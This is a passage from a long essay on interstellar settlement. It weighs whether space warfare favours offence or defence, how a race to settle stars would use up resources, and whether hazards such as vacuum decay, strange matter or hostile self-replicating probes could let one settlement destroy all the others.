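Lasers give no warning, but they have to be aimed at where the target will be. Lukas Finnveden argued in a comment on Stone's essay that a target that moves unpredictably is very hard to hit from far away. A gunner at Proxima sees a habitat near the Sun as it was 4.2 years ago, and the beam takes another 4.2 years to arrive. A habitat that accelerated at a millionth of Earth's gravity over those 8.4 years could be more than 350 million kilometres from where it would otherwise have been, over twice the distance from Earth to the Sun. Finnveden put the chance that offence dominates at under half, and said he was not very confident.

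The attacker's uncertainty grows with distance. From 100 light-years away, it sees defences as they were a century ago, its weapons need at least another century to arrive, and it waits a third century to find out whether they worked. By then a defender that survived could have rebuilt, which Stone expects to take fewer resources than sending weapons between stars. So the attacker has to send enough to beat any defence that might exist by the time its weapons arrive. These delays weaken deterrence in one way, since neither side knows what the other has, but they also make a first strike a poor way to feel safe.

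An attacker that wants to take a system, not just wreck it, must send ships that can stop when they arrive. In an essay extracted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge explains that invaders cannot count on any equipment at the destination to slow them down, so they must carry their braking fuel and then more fuel to accelerate that fuel. Sandberg's figures for fusion rockets show how quickly the fuel requirement grows. The exhaust would also reveal that the fleet was arriving.

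Millidge's essay, *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, is about wars between galaxies, and he warns that he is not a physicist. Rob Wiblin, of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has examined the analysis in detail. A prepared defender would take its stars apart and spread the fuel among billions of habitats on random orbits, watch for incoming objects far outside the galaxy, and keep hidden weapons to retaliate. Wiblin concludes that an attacker would almost certainly use more resources than it could gain, and that whoever settles a galaxy first probably keeps it. The exceptions are attackers who value destruction for its own sake, and defenders who have gathered around fixed, predictable targets.

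The defender's advantage in this analysis grows with distance, so the analysis is a poor guide to conflict between neighbouring stars. A fast projectile from Proxima would give 16 days' warning, compared with 25,000 years for one from Andromeda. Planets cannot dodge. An array of lasers about eight kilometres across at Alpha Centauri A, a Sun-like star close to Proxima, could in principle focus infrared light onto a spot no wider than Earth. The star gives off enough energy to boil Earth's oceans in under ten seconds. Building a weapon that used even a small part of that energy would be a huge undertaking, but so would building a Dyson swarm.

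The balance also changes as a settlement grows. Stone expects fights between newly arrived spacecraft to favour the attacker for perhaps 20 years, until the settlers have a basic Dyson swarm. A government at home that feared the settlers would therefore have a reason to strike early. But news of their arrival would reach it at the speed of light, and its fastest weapon would take just as long to get there, so the strike would land within 20 years only if the settlement were less than 10 light-years away. Fewer than a dozen star systems are that close. To hit a more distant settlement in time, the government would have to fire before it knew whether the settlers had arrived, let alone whether they were hostile.

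Stone reversed his view partly because he was asking a different question. His later estimate is about two star systems fighting over the energy of stars, where the attacker has to capture the swarm and hold it. In 2025 he was also thinking of hazards with no defence, such as vacuum decay, a collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. His sequel, *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, still lists vacuum decay among the dangers that worry him most. He also thinks killing biological people is much easier than defeating the machines that run a swarm, since an attacker could spread radiation over a wide area, so his 1 to 5 applies better to machines than to us.

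### What strong defence would allow

Strong defence could achieve some of what people want from a singleton. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks how humanity might avoid what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. He gives the spread of farming as a historical example. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but they won because there were more of them. He sees three possible ways out. A world government could ban harmful practices that give a competitive advantage, rivals could agree not to use them, or defence could be so strong that each community can ignore what its competitors do.

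The Andaman islanders in the Indian Ocean may be a case of strong defence. Farmers could not reach them until ocean navigation improved, so the islanders could go on hunting and gathering, as some still do. Distance might protect settlements around other stars in a similar way. Assadi describes how communities with uncompetitive values could compete hard until they are safe and only then live as they wish.

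He is unsure that technology will favour defence, or that people would give up consumption now for benefits so far ahead. He thinks an evolutionary future is unavoidable if all three ways out fail, so its probability is at least the chance that they all fail. Someone who thinks each has an even chance of failing, even after the others have failed, has to accept at least a one in eight chance of that future. A singleton is just one of the three solutions, and someone confident in defence has less need of it. The islanders lost their protection once ships could reach them, though, so the defence has to last.

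### A dilemma for control from home

If defence has the advantage, home cannot govern a distant settlement by force but has little to fear from it. If offence has the advantage, the settlement is dangerous, but home can coerce it with the same kinds of weapons. Either way, the case for stopping departures looks weaker. This reasoning does not apply in several situations.

One problem is cruelty inside a settlement, which Forethought also fears and which could continue even if home were perfectly safe. In another comment on Stone's essay, Aviel Parrack says he found strong defence reassuring until he considered settlements that torture their inhabitants and that no just war could stop.

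A settlement could also use cruelty as a threat. If it knew that a neighbour cared about suffering wherever it occurs, it could threaten to create billions of minds in agony, behind its own defences, unless the neighbour gave it something. Shipping matter between stars takes a lot of energy, but the neighbour could hand over inventions or promise to leave certain stars alone. Ćirković notes that people have discussed eternal punishment on web forums with no reference to space, but distance and strong defences matter here because they keep outsiders from intervening.

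It is uncertain whether settlements would want to fight or threaten one another. Assadi quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who describes two opposing effects of wealth on conflict. A rich neighbour offers more to rob or extort, but the richer you are yourself, the less you care about each extra dollar. Garfinkel thinks the second effect is strong enough to make conflict less attractive overall. Assadi warns that this depends on present-day human psychology. Wealth might not have the same effect on beings that always wanted more stars or more copies of themselves.

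Giving in to extortion might not help much. Assadi gives the example of two countries that agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war. They could avoid fighting by dividing the disputed resources accordingly, but the stronger country could then use its new resources to demand more. An extorter could also come back for more. It is better to be known for never giving in, since carrying out the threat would then leave the extorter worse off. Assadi discusses AI systems that might bind themselves to promises and prove it by sharing their code, although he is not convinced that this will be easy. If it is, an extorter could bind itself to carry out its threat just as firmly as its target could bind itself to refuse. Settlements decades apart might both do so before hearing from each other, and the extorter would then carry out its threat, causing suffering that benefits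 nobody.

It is also doubtful that home could coerce settlements, even if attackers have the advantage over defenders. Home could threaten to destroy a settlement, which might deter an attack but could hardly enforce laws. Weapons that ruin a planet can't single out lawbreakers, so most of the people killed would probably have done nothing wrong, and the settlement could make the same threat in return. Home would also be acting on old information. If it punished a regime 50 light-years away, the strike would land at least a century after the crime, and could easily hit the grandchildren of those responsible or the rebels who had overthrown them.

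Earth might also be much easier to attack than the settlement. Both halves of the dilemma assume that the two sides are equally easy to attack, but Earth has billions of people on a planet whose orbit anyone can predict, while a settlement of machines could scatter itself among moving habitats from the start. The settlement could then threaten Earth while being safe from attack itself. Wiblin thinks humanity could almost certainly have backups of its civilisation on random orbits around the Sun within a thousand years. That would protect the civilisation, though not the people still living on Earth. An authority worried mainly about an attack on Earth could hold back departures until the backups existed. By Ord's figures, waiting a thousand years would put about one in five million reachable galaxies out of reach.

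## What would a race to settle space use up?

A group with no rivals would lose little by waiting a thousand years to settle space. When several groups want the same stars, a rival may take some of them during each year of delay, so each group has a reason to leave early and use a lot of resources to travel faster. Bostrom's worry that such a race could burn up the cosmic commons comes from Hanson's 1998 paper, although Hanson expects the race to leave most of the commons unburnt.

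### How a frontier selects for speed

Hanson pictures space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A seed is a probe that lands at an oasis and uses local material to grow into a settlement, which then launches more seeds. The colonists choose how long to stay before launching, how many seeds to send, how far and fast to send them, and how heavily to protect them. Staying longer gives them more to launch with, though growth slows once the best material runs out. Dust, cosmic rays and breakdowns are more likely to destroy a seed on a longer flight.

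A race depends on the average speed of the whole lineage, which is the distance from one landing to the next divided by the time between them, including the stay before the next launch. Suppose, using invented numbers, that seeds fly at half the speed of light and that half of the remaining seeds fail every ten light-years. The table shows how far colonists could aim and still expect one seed to arrive.

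| Stay at each star | Seeds launched | Distance at which one survives | Time from landing to landing | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 20 light-years | 50 years | 0.40c |
| 20 years | 64 | 60 light-years | 140 years | 0.43c |
| 40 years | 200 | 76 light-years | 193 years | 0.40c |

Colonists who stay 20 years at each stop move fastest. If they leave sooner, they make too many stops. Waiting another two decades gets them seeds that take them only a little further.

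This matters even if nobody wants to win, because colonists who spend longer at each star fall behind the front, however many of them there may be. A second lineage that also launches 64 seeds, but spends ten extra years at each star on art or on its children, would average 0.40c. After 100,000 light-years, about the width of the Milky Way, it would be almost 17,000 years behind and would find the good stars occupied.

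Hanson concludes that, under the same pressure, only one of all the seeds a settlement launches survives on average at a stable leading edge. If two seeds from each star regularly got through, some colonists would eventually launch a little earlier or aim a little further, still leave descendants, and pull ahead of everyone else. He also expects colonists to devote enormous resources to protecting seeds. If the risk per light-year is constant, halving it raises a one-in-a-trillion chance of survival to one in a million, so it would be worth using up to a million times as many resources on each seed.

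Hanson assumes that nothing travels faster than light and that technology has stopped improving. Colonists must want different things and be free to act on those wants, and the wave must last enough generations for slower lineages to drop out of the lead. Above all, he assumes that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so each one goes to whoever lands first. He thinks such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of light speed. If everyone respected ownership of a star before anybody had arrived there, there would be no gain from landing first and the pressure for speed would disappear.

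### What burns and what is left

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. The kindling is whatever supports fast growth, perhaps asteroids with a good mix of elements and plenty of sunlight. The trunks may include most of the starlight, the bulk of the stars and the great clouds of gas. Colonists who fall behind the front stay longer at each star and accept poorer sites, but they will not tolerate growth below some minimum rate.

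Hanson was partly trying to explain how aliens could have passed through our region and left it looking untouched. He cites a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars, which found that local matter intercepts less than one per cent of each star's light. His paper therefore predicts large regions full of unused resources, and it doesn't estimate what share of the total the race destroys. That share could be tiny, since a settlement that captured all of its star's light for a century before launching would use about a hundred-millionth of what a star like the Sun gives off in ten billion years.

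Most of the loss in this picture comes from neglect. The stragglers chase the frontier instead of building lasting civilisations, and the light of the stars they leave behind goes unused. Hanson concedes that he has not carefully considered whether slower colonists with other preferences might follow and use what the first wave left. They would arrive late, and a second wave from the same origin, moving at 79 per cent of the first wave's speed, would have covered only about half the volume at any given time.

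Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) describes the same race as it might look in a million years, but with much more activity behind the frontier. Life at the front is still poor, because colonists who spend on luxuries fall back. But a lineage can stay competitive for a long time while diverting a tiny fraction of its resources to settlers who stay put. With nobody else around, those settlers would fill the empty oases near them, and even a moderately developed oasis could repel invaders with far fewer resources than the invaders would need. The character of most settled space would then depend on which settlers the front-runners happened to leave behind. Hanson calls these settlers' behaviour somewhat arbitrary, since the race selects against leaving anyone behind but has little influence on who is left.

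He estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions fit at least 5 per cent of our descendants. This is a modest claim, given that Bostrom counts the scenario among the main problems a singleton might solve.

Hanson's two accounts together imply that colonists in a race would do best to leave home at about the time home loses the power to catch them, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to organise settlement later. In 1998 he found, for the cases he could solve, that colonists who want to stay competitive should not leave in earnest until growth at home starts to slow, because until then they gain more by staying. In 2008 he argued that an authority at home can deal with unruly colonists only while home is still growing or innovating quickly, because it can then send richer and more advanced ships to overrun them. Once enough varied colonists have left fast enough, threats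 and rewards from home stop working.

### What speed costs

A ship moving at a fraction v of light speed has kinetic energy equal to (γ − 1) times its rest energy, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²) and rest energy is the energy contained in its mass (E = mc²). If the launcher wastes nothing and the ship brakes with an engine that turns matter entirely into light, delivering one kilogram uses up 1/(1 − v) kilograms of matter in total, including the payload and the braking fuel.

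| Speed | Kinetic energy per unit of rest energy | Matter used per kilogram delivered | Years behind a light signal after 1,000 light-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 0.15 | 2 kg | 1,000 |
| 0.9c | 1.3 | 10 kg | 111 |
| 0.99c | 6.1 | 100 kg | 10 |
| 0.999c | 21 | 1,000 kg | 1 |

Each extra nine in the travel speed, such as going from 0.99c to 0.999c, multiplies the matter used by ten. Over a thousand light-years, that increase saves nine years and uses 900 more kilograms of matter for every kilogram delivered.

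A civilisation with a Dyson swarm may still be able to supply this energy easily. A tonne moving at 0.99c carries about as much energy as humanity uses in a year, which the Sun gives off in less than two microseconds. But if the first arrival takes the whole star, a day's lead is worth as much as a century's, so rivals might keep using more energy to get closer to the speed of light, well beyond the speed a lone traveller would choose.

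Gas between the stars would eventually limit how fast the ships could go. At about 0.997c, the heating limit for Sandberg's one-metre cube, delivering a kilogram uses roughly 300 kilograms of matter. Sending a one-tonne payload at that speed to each of 100 billion stars in the Milky Way would take as much matter as an asteroid less than 30 kilometres across. Braking with fusion rockets would take far more, but still under a third of Jupiter's mass if the launchers were still perfect. So a race for speed alone probably cannot use up much of a galaxy's matter, provided that ships fly directly to their destinations.

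### A race with only one or two generations

Sandberg models such a race. Two groups start from the same place at the same time and launch probes at distant targets. They can turn matter wholly into energy and aim accurately across cosmic distances. A group keeps any star it claims, because a defender about to lose the star could burn it first. A group that makes a fraction f of its matter into probes, and burns the rest to launch them, reaches √(1 − f²) of light speed. Burning half gives 87% of light speed, and burning nine-tenths gives 99.5%.

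If each group can see what the other is doing, the richer one wins everything. It copies the poorer group's launches and uses its surplus to make its own probes slightly faster. The poorer group could concentrate on a few targets, but the richer one would notice and do the same. Secrecy is the poorer group's best hope, so Sandberg thinks it may want to launch early and stealthily. Once probes reach the speed limit, extra wealth can't make them faster, so a group might instead launch huge numbers of unreliable probes, each with a small chance of winning. Sandberg regards this as one of the few situations in which using up very large amounts of matter on the race is rational.

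A group can also lose by setting out too soon. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80 per cent of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light-years away at 0.83c and takes 240 years. Its poorer rival can manage only 0.55c, which would take about 360 years. If the rival first settles nearby stars and burns what it finds there to make one faster trip, it arrives after 214 years. To win, it must gather fuel for between 7 and 40 years, because a shorter time yields too little fuel and a longer one gives the richer group too long a lead.

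Nearby stars can supply this fuel because the amount of matter within reach grows with the cube of distance. According to Sandberg, one solar system's worth of matter could send about 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms of probes, half the mass of Saturn's moon Enceladus, to each of ten billion stars at 0.96c. He concludes that the race would use a very small part of the resources the racers can reach as fuel, and that large-scale settlement need not waste significant resources.

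He and Hanson disagree mainly about the number of stops. Hanson's selection effect builds up over many generations. Ships that fly directly to every reachable galaxy, and from there to every star, need only two generations, so a lineage that is one per cent slower has little time to fall behind. Hanson assumed in 2008 that no seed would reliably and rapidly cross a million light-years in one voyage. If that is right, settlement between galaxies would need many stops and might well look like his frontier. His assumption doesn't rule out direct flights within the Milky Way, where every star is much closer than that, though he expects frequent stops to be faster.

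### Can settlers with other aims keep up?

Settlers who care only about expansion would not necessarily win even a long race. Settlers who want to fill the stars with happy lives could race just as hard and pursue that goal once there was nothing left to claim. Their probes would differ only in carrying instructions for what to do after the race. A probe already has to carry an AI, maps of the sky and an archive of technology, so the instructions might add a billionth to its data and slow it by perhaps a trillionth. After ten billion light-years it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, a delay of less than four days. Random events, such as a collision with a grain of dust, would matter far more.

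The expansion of the universe limits how far anyone can go. Without that limit, even this handicap would eventually decide the race. Engineers can also protect stored instructions from copying errors much better than cells protect their genes, by comparing redundant copies. And racing becomes less worthwhile as space fills up, because burning one of the last stars gains nothing.

This is a good answer to the fear that decent values must lose, but it doesn't address the fear of waste. Settlers who match a wasteful rival burn as much as the rival while the race lasts. They also have to trust that their distant descendants, after billions of years of racing, will recognise when to stop. Hanson's stay-put settlers make that easier, because a lineage can stop at one star while it races on from another.

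The more serious handicap may be hesitation at the start. If two groups can both reach the highest practical speed, a group that spends a century deciding whether to go, or what its probes should do on arrival, cannot make up the time on the way and arrives a century late at every star the other has chosen. Giving probes good goals adds almost no mass, but working out those goals takes time, which gives cautious groups a reason to want everyone's departure delayed.

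### Could racers burn a galaxy?

Two proposals would let a race consume much more than Sandberg allows. One of them, *Relativistic Colonization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that his kind of probe wastes its voyage by lying inert. It proposes a probe that would gather matter as it flew, copy itself, and carry a working society that kept improving the engines. The probe would arrive as a swarm spread over a whole galaxy. An inert probe that had landed 10,000 years earlier would by then have settled at most the stars within 10,000 light-years of where it landed, a small part of a large galaxy.

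The post expects competition among such swarms to turn a large share of all reachable matter, perhaps most of it, into rocket exhaust. Matter between the galaxies is nearly at rest, so a fast ship can use some of it only by throwing the rest backwards to bring that part up to the ship's speed. The faster the ship, the more it has to throw away, and the exhaust is then harder for anyone behind to use.

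Commenters replied that stopping to gather fuel, or accelerating it to the ship's speed, would slow the ship. They added that going from 0.99c to 0.999c gains very little, and that a detour to refuel that lengthened the route by just one per cent would cancel the gain. The post's author answered that ships could refuel rarely enough to average more than 0.9c, and would then compete to make fewer stops.

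Matter is also spread thinly, which makes it hard to collect. Averaged over the whole universe, ordinary matter comes to about a quarter of a proton per cubic metre. A collector would sweep up about four grams per square metre over a billion light-years, so it would have to be half a kilometre on each side to gather one tonne over that distance. Gas inside a galaxy is far denser, and each square metre would collect four grams in only about 400 light-years. But burning most of the matter between galaxies would require collectors that covered most of the sky, and it isn't obvious why a racer would build them.

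Rivals could also use up resources building up their numbers and weapons. Suppose two powers each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, empty one. Each burns part of what it owns, and its share of the new galaxy equals its share of everything burnt. Economists use this kind of contest to study lobbying and patent races. Each power keeps burning until burning a little more would lose as much as it gains, which happens when each has burnt a quarter of a galaxy, or half of its holdings. They split the second galaxy equally, so each finishes with three-quarters of a galaxy instead of the whole galaxy it would have had under a truce. If ten powers had shared the first galaxy equally, they would together burn 90 per cent of it.

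These losses depend on how much a power gains by burning more than its rival. If burning twice as much raised its share only from 50 to about 52 per cent, each of the two powers would burn 5 per cent of its holdings. A speed race near the dust limit is probably like this. A race to land more ships at each star, or to win the fighting there, could be closer to the first case, especially since Stone expects newly arrived craft to be easier to attack than to defend.

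To use up a galaxy, the racers would also have to extract its energy quickly. Stars release their energy over billions of years, so a racer that relied on starlight alone could use only about a ten-thousandth of a Sun-like star's lifetime output in a million-year race. To use more, it would need a way to turn stellar matter into energy quickly, perhaps by feeding the matter to very small black holes, which should radiate their mass away. Nobody knows whether that is practical. If it isn't, the race would leave most of the galaxy's energy unused.

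### How much would a singleton save?

Even without rivals, a singleton would devote a lot of resources to speed, because faster ships can reach more of the universe. Going from 0.9c to 0.99c adds about a third to the matter within reach, while going from 0.99c to 0.999c adds less than 3 per cent. A singleton that wanted as much of the universe as possible would make the first improvement and perhaps the second. At the frontier, it would save only the resources that rivals would use to go faster still.

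On Sandberg's assumptions, a singleton would save a negligible amount, and nobody would create one for that reason. Hanson's frontier uses up the fast-growing resources, whose value is unknown. In the contest for a second galaxy, a singleton would save a quarter of everything the two powers could have had between them, and more if there were more powers. This large loss requires both proportional returns to effort and a fast way to burn stars.

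Settled property rights would prevent the same losses, because powers that had agreed in advance on who should have which stars would gain nothing by arriving first. A commenter on *Relativistic Colonization* suggested that humanity should form a singleton before it develops powerful space technology. The author replied that describing a specific failure shows more precisely what coordination is needed to prevent it. The failure here is a race for unowned stars, so the least coordination that would prevent it is an agreement on who owns them.

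Powers that want stars for some further purpose should welcome such an agreement, since they all lose by burning fuel to no effect. Settlers who value expansion for its own sake have no reason to sign, because they don't regard the fuel as wasted. They would land wherever they could. The strong defence that makes war between stars unlikely would then protect them, because the rightful owner might use more resources evicting them than it would gain from the star. Owners could guard against this by occupying their stars early, which would start the race again, or by stopping the settlers before they left.

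The possible loss is much larger behind the frontier, because nearly all of settled space ends up there. Sandberg warns that if settlers lose contact without good ground rules, early conflicts or a habit of using resources too soon could waste far more than the race itself. He cites an argument that using resources too early could lose a factor of 10³⁰, on the theory that computing takes less energy as the universe cools. Other researchers dispute that theory, but the waste could be far smaller and still exceed the fuel the racers burn.

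Property rights would not stop owners from wasting resources, since an owner who squanders a star violates no one else's claim. A singleton could prevent this waste if its rules still bound settlers after they lost contact with it. Otherwise, its best opportunity would be to choose the first settlers and their instructions, since on Hanson's account later arrivals would struggle to displace them.

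## Could one settlement destroy all the others?

Strong defences would make it hard to take a star by force, but they would be useless against a disaster that spreads through space by itself. Jordan Stone's argument against interstellar travel relies on the possibility of such disasters. Stone defines a galactic x-risk as an event that could destroy the long-term potential of a spacefaring civilisation of any size. If such an event is possible, a single settlement among millions could ruin the rest, on purpose or by accident, and nobody could repair the damage.

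### Empty space may not be stable

Physicists describe particles as ripples in fields that fill all of space, and the vacuum as the state in which those fields have the least energy. *Destroying the universe*, an online essay, points out that there may be several states in which the fields can settle, just as a ball can rest in a hollow high on a mountain or on the valley floor. Physicists call a state like the hollow a false or metastable vacuum. It seems stable to anyone inside it, but the fields have a small chance of quantum tunnelling through the barrier to a lower state. The higher the barrier, the longer this is likely to take.

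The change would start in a tiny bubble. A bubble of radius R needs energy to make its wall and releases energy from its interior, so in the simplest approximation its total energy is

E = 4πR²σ − (4/3)πR³ΔV,

where σ is the energy of each unit of wall and ΔV is the energy released per unit of volume. Below a radius of 2σ/ΔV the wall costs too much and the bubble collapses. Above it, every step outwards releases more than it costs, so the bubble grows at almost the speed of light. Particles inside would have different masses and forces, so matter as we know it could not survive. People in its path would get almost no warning, because light from the bubble would arrive only just ahead of the wall.

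Physicists suspect that our vacuum is metastable because of the Higgs field, which gives particles such as electrons their mass. The field's value today is 246 GeV (a proton's mass is equivalent to about one GeV). At much larger values, its energy is roughly λh⁴/4, where h is the value of the field and λ measures how strongly the field acts on itself. λ changes with h, and the top quark, the heaviest known particle, makes it fall as h increases. In the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and every force except gravity, λ becomes negative near 10¹⁰ GeV, and beyond that point the field would have less energy than it has now.

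Whether this happens depends on the mass of the top quark. According to Baer and Barger's *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), the vacuum is completely stable only if that mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV. *Constraining the real singlet extension of the Standard Model* (2026) gives the measured mass as 172.4 ± 0.7 GeV, which is too close to that limit to rule out stability. According to *Vacuum Stability in the Standard Model and Beyond* (2024), a more precise average of 172.57 ± 0.29 GeV disagrees with stability by three standard deviations. But that average depends on simulations of how top quarks form and decay, and another average is only 0.7 standard deviations from fitting a stable vacuum.

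Baer and Barger expect a future electron-positron collider to measure the mass to within a few hundredths of a GeV. That could show whether the Standard Model predicts a stable vacuum, but not whether the model still holds at 10¹⁰ GeV, nearly a million times the energy of collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. Undiscovered heavier particles could make the vacuum stable even if the Standard Model predicts that it isn't.

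Even a metastable vacuum would almost certainly not decay by itself. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (Baratella, Nemevšek and colleagues, 2024) calculates a rate of 10⁻⁸⁷¹ per billion years in a cube of space 3.3 billion light-years on each side. The paper corrects an error that made the previous estimate a million times too low, but this correction is small compared with the effect of measurement errors, which could shift the exponent by hundreds. If the strength of the strong nuclear force differed from its measured value by one standard deviation in the direction that makes decay more likely, the rate would still be only about 10⁻⁶⁶².

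### Could anyone start it deliberately?

When people worried that particle colliders might trigger vacuum decay, physicists answered that the universe had already survived more energetic collisions, so it should survive those in colliders. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have probably collided with each other at about 10¹¹ GeV, several million times the energy of the Large Hadron Collider.

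The colliders are safe, but the argument doesn't cover everything an advanced civilisation might do. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculates that a growing bubble must contain roughly a thousand overlapping Higgs particles. Two colliding particles almost never turn into a thousand in the right arrangement, however energetic they are. He puts the odds at around one in a number with more than 400 digits, while the number of sufficiently energetic cosmic-ray collisions in history has at most about 70 digits. *High-energy limit of collision-induced false vacuum decay* (2015) also found that the odds stay exponentially small at any energy, in a simplified model with one dimension of space.

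So cosmic rays could not have destroyed the vacuum even if it is metastable, and we can infer little from its survival about whether something else could destroy it. Strumia thinks that a process in which very many particles arrive together might avoid the suppression, and that cosmic rays have never collided in that way at the necessary energy. The total energy would be small, about 500 joules if the barrier is at 10¹⁰ GeV, or roughly enough to lift a 50-kilogram person by a metre. The difficulty is concentrating it into a region billions of times smaller than a proton. He says that doing this artificially is a futuristic and unrealistic idea.

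*The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 105 researchers, 20 of whom replied. On average, they put the probability that our vacuum is metastable at 45.6 per cent, but their answers varied widely. Seven gave between 70 and 95 per cent, mostly because the Standard Model predicts metastability. Seven gave 10 per cent or less, many of them because they don't trust the Standard Model at the relevant energies. The other six said 50 per cent, often to mean that nobody can know.

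The survey then asked whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven said there was no chance. Five gave 90 per cent or more, because they thought a determined civilisation could eventually do anything the laws of physics permit. The paper gives the average as 18.8 per cent, but if the individual answers are right, those five and two others who answered 10 and 50 per cent bring it to at least 25.5. Multiplying either average by 45.6 per cent gives a chance of about one in ten that someone could trigger vacuum decay.

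Both sides gave weak reasons. Four of those who said it was impossible argued that nature would already have done it, perhaps in the heat of the early universe. But Strumia says that heat also raises the barrier between the two states, so a hot universe could have survived events that would destroy a cold one. In reply to the other side, a commenter on Stone's essay said that physics permits a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could make one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms.

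The survey may also be biased. Its authors suspect that some respondents gave low answers to avoid alarming the public about colliders, and some physicists declined to take part for the same reason.

### Strange matter and hostile probes

Ordinary atomic nuclei are made of two kinds of quark, up and down. Some physicists have suggested that matter containing a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. If so, and if a lump of this strange matter could absorb ordinary nuclei, the lump might convert everything it touched into more strange matter. Stone suggests that colliding neutron stars might release such lumps, or that an advanced civilisation might make them.

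Strange matter would spread much more slowly than vacuum decay, because it has to touch what it converts. A converted planet would stay in its orbit, and if something threw pieces of it towards other stars, most would miss. Neutron stars have collided in the Milky Way many times over billions of years, yet the planets and stars we can see are still made of ordinary matter. This suggests that these collisions either don't release lumps of strange matter or release lumps that don't spread. Someone could make strange matter and deliver it to one star after another, but most of the threat would then come from the delivery system.

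Hostile self-replicating probes would be such a system, and they need no unknown physics. Stone quotes the novelist Charlie Stross, who imagines one malicious civilisation sending out a single probe instructed to attack any planet with signs of technology. Its copies could cross the Milky Way in a little over 100,000 years at close to light speed, or in more than a million years at a tenth of light speed.

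Lukas Finnveden replied that Stross's example is about killing young civilisations before they develop technology, and that an advanced civilisation could watch for probes and destroy them before they built up enough weapons. It would usually have enough time. If probes travelled at 0.99c straight from their first attack to settlers 10,000 light-years away, the settlers would see the attack a century before the probes arrived. At a tenth of light speed, they would have 90,000 years' warning.

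A civilisation with a Dyson swarm could still be destroyed in at least two ways, although another commenter argued that it would be almost invulnerable unless we are very wrong about physics. Vacuum decay would destroy the swarm, and the Standard Model and the best current measurements together predict that the vacuum is metastable. Attackers could also overwhelm the swarm. Even if an attacker needed five times the defender's resources, as Stone now estimates, probes that had taken a thousand empty stars could combine their output against one inhabited star. *What to do in a vulnerable universe*, Stone's 2026 sequel, therefore treats probes as fairly easy to defend against unless they can grow in uninhabited space first. They would be most dangerous early in settlement, when nearly every star is empty and most are unwatched.

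### Stone's table of guesses

In June 2025 Stone guessed the chance that each hazard is possible and the chance that it would end a galactic civilisation if it happened. The last column is the product of the two.

| Hazard | Possible | Would end a galactic civilisation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Strange matter | 20% | 80% | 16% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% | 50% |
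| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Changes to the laws or constants of physics | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Contact with other universes | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Collapse of society or loss of its values | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% | 68% |

If these were independent, the chance that at least one hazard is both possible and fatal would be 99.6 per cent. Stone also thought it extremely likely that the list contains a real threat to a galactic civilisation.

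In his comment, Finnveden objected that the table's 50 per cent for vacuum decay came from a survey question about whether decay is possible at all, and that respondents thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger it. Stone replied that he was persuaded by the respondents who thought a sufficiently advanced civilisation could do anything physically possible. Finnveden was quite worried about something like social collapse, but said it doesn't start in one place and spread everywhere, which the argument requires. He thought superintelligence and aliens were dangerous mainly if attack is easier than defence, and he doubted that it is.

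Stone now thinks defence has the advantage, which undermines his own figures for probes, superintelligence and aliens. Without those three rows and the one for social collapse, the chance of at least one fatal hazard falls to 71 per cent. The remaining rows are also doubtful. Stone says that particle decay would mostly be local, and that an advanced civilisation could probably contain strange matter, which fits badly with his 80 per cent. Another universe could collide with ours whether or not anyone settled space, so that risk is no reason to keep people at home. If we count only vacuum decay, at one in ten, and strange matter, at Stone's own 16 per cent, the chance of at least one fatal hazard is about a quarter.

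*What to do in a vulnerable universe* puts the chance that such hazards are real and capable of destroying a galactic civilisation at between 20 and 70 per cent, "depending on the day". The sequel also adds two candidates: an idea so contagious and harmful that civilisations collapse when they hear it, and faster-than-light travel, which might let an attacker strike before anyone could see it coming, or even before it had set out. Such ships would also help an authority at home, however, by removing the delay that makes distant settlements hard to govern.

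Stone suspects that he has named fewer than half of the real hazards. To estimate how many remain unknown, he listed 100 threats from space to Earth by decade of discovery and found signs that the rate of discovery has peaked. But we can't learn much from such a list about dangers that depend on physics nobody has worked out, so the unknown hazards are a reason for caution that is very hard to quantify.

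### How small chances add up

Stone argues that if a hazard of this kind is possible, someone will almost certainly cause it. If each of N star systems independently has a probability p of doing so, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Suppose the chance p that any one system destroys all the others is one in a million over its whole history. With a thousand systems, the chance of disaster is about 0.1 per cent. With a million it is 63 per cent, and with a billion disaster is almost certain. If each system were a thousand times safer but there were a thousand times as many of them, the overall risk would be about the same.

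This calculation takes for granted that physics allows the hazard. If q is the probability that it does, the total is

q × [1 − (1 − p)ᴺ],

which can never exceed q. If there is a 25 per cent chance that physics allows the hazard, a billion reckless settlements face a 25 per cent chance of disaster, and so do a trillion. Either all of them can do it or none of them can, so adding more settlements is not like rolling more dice.

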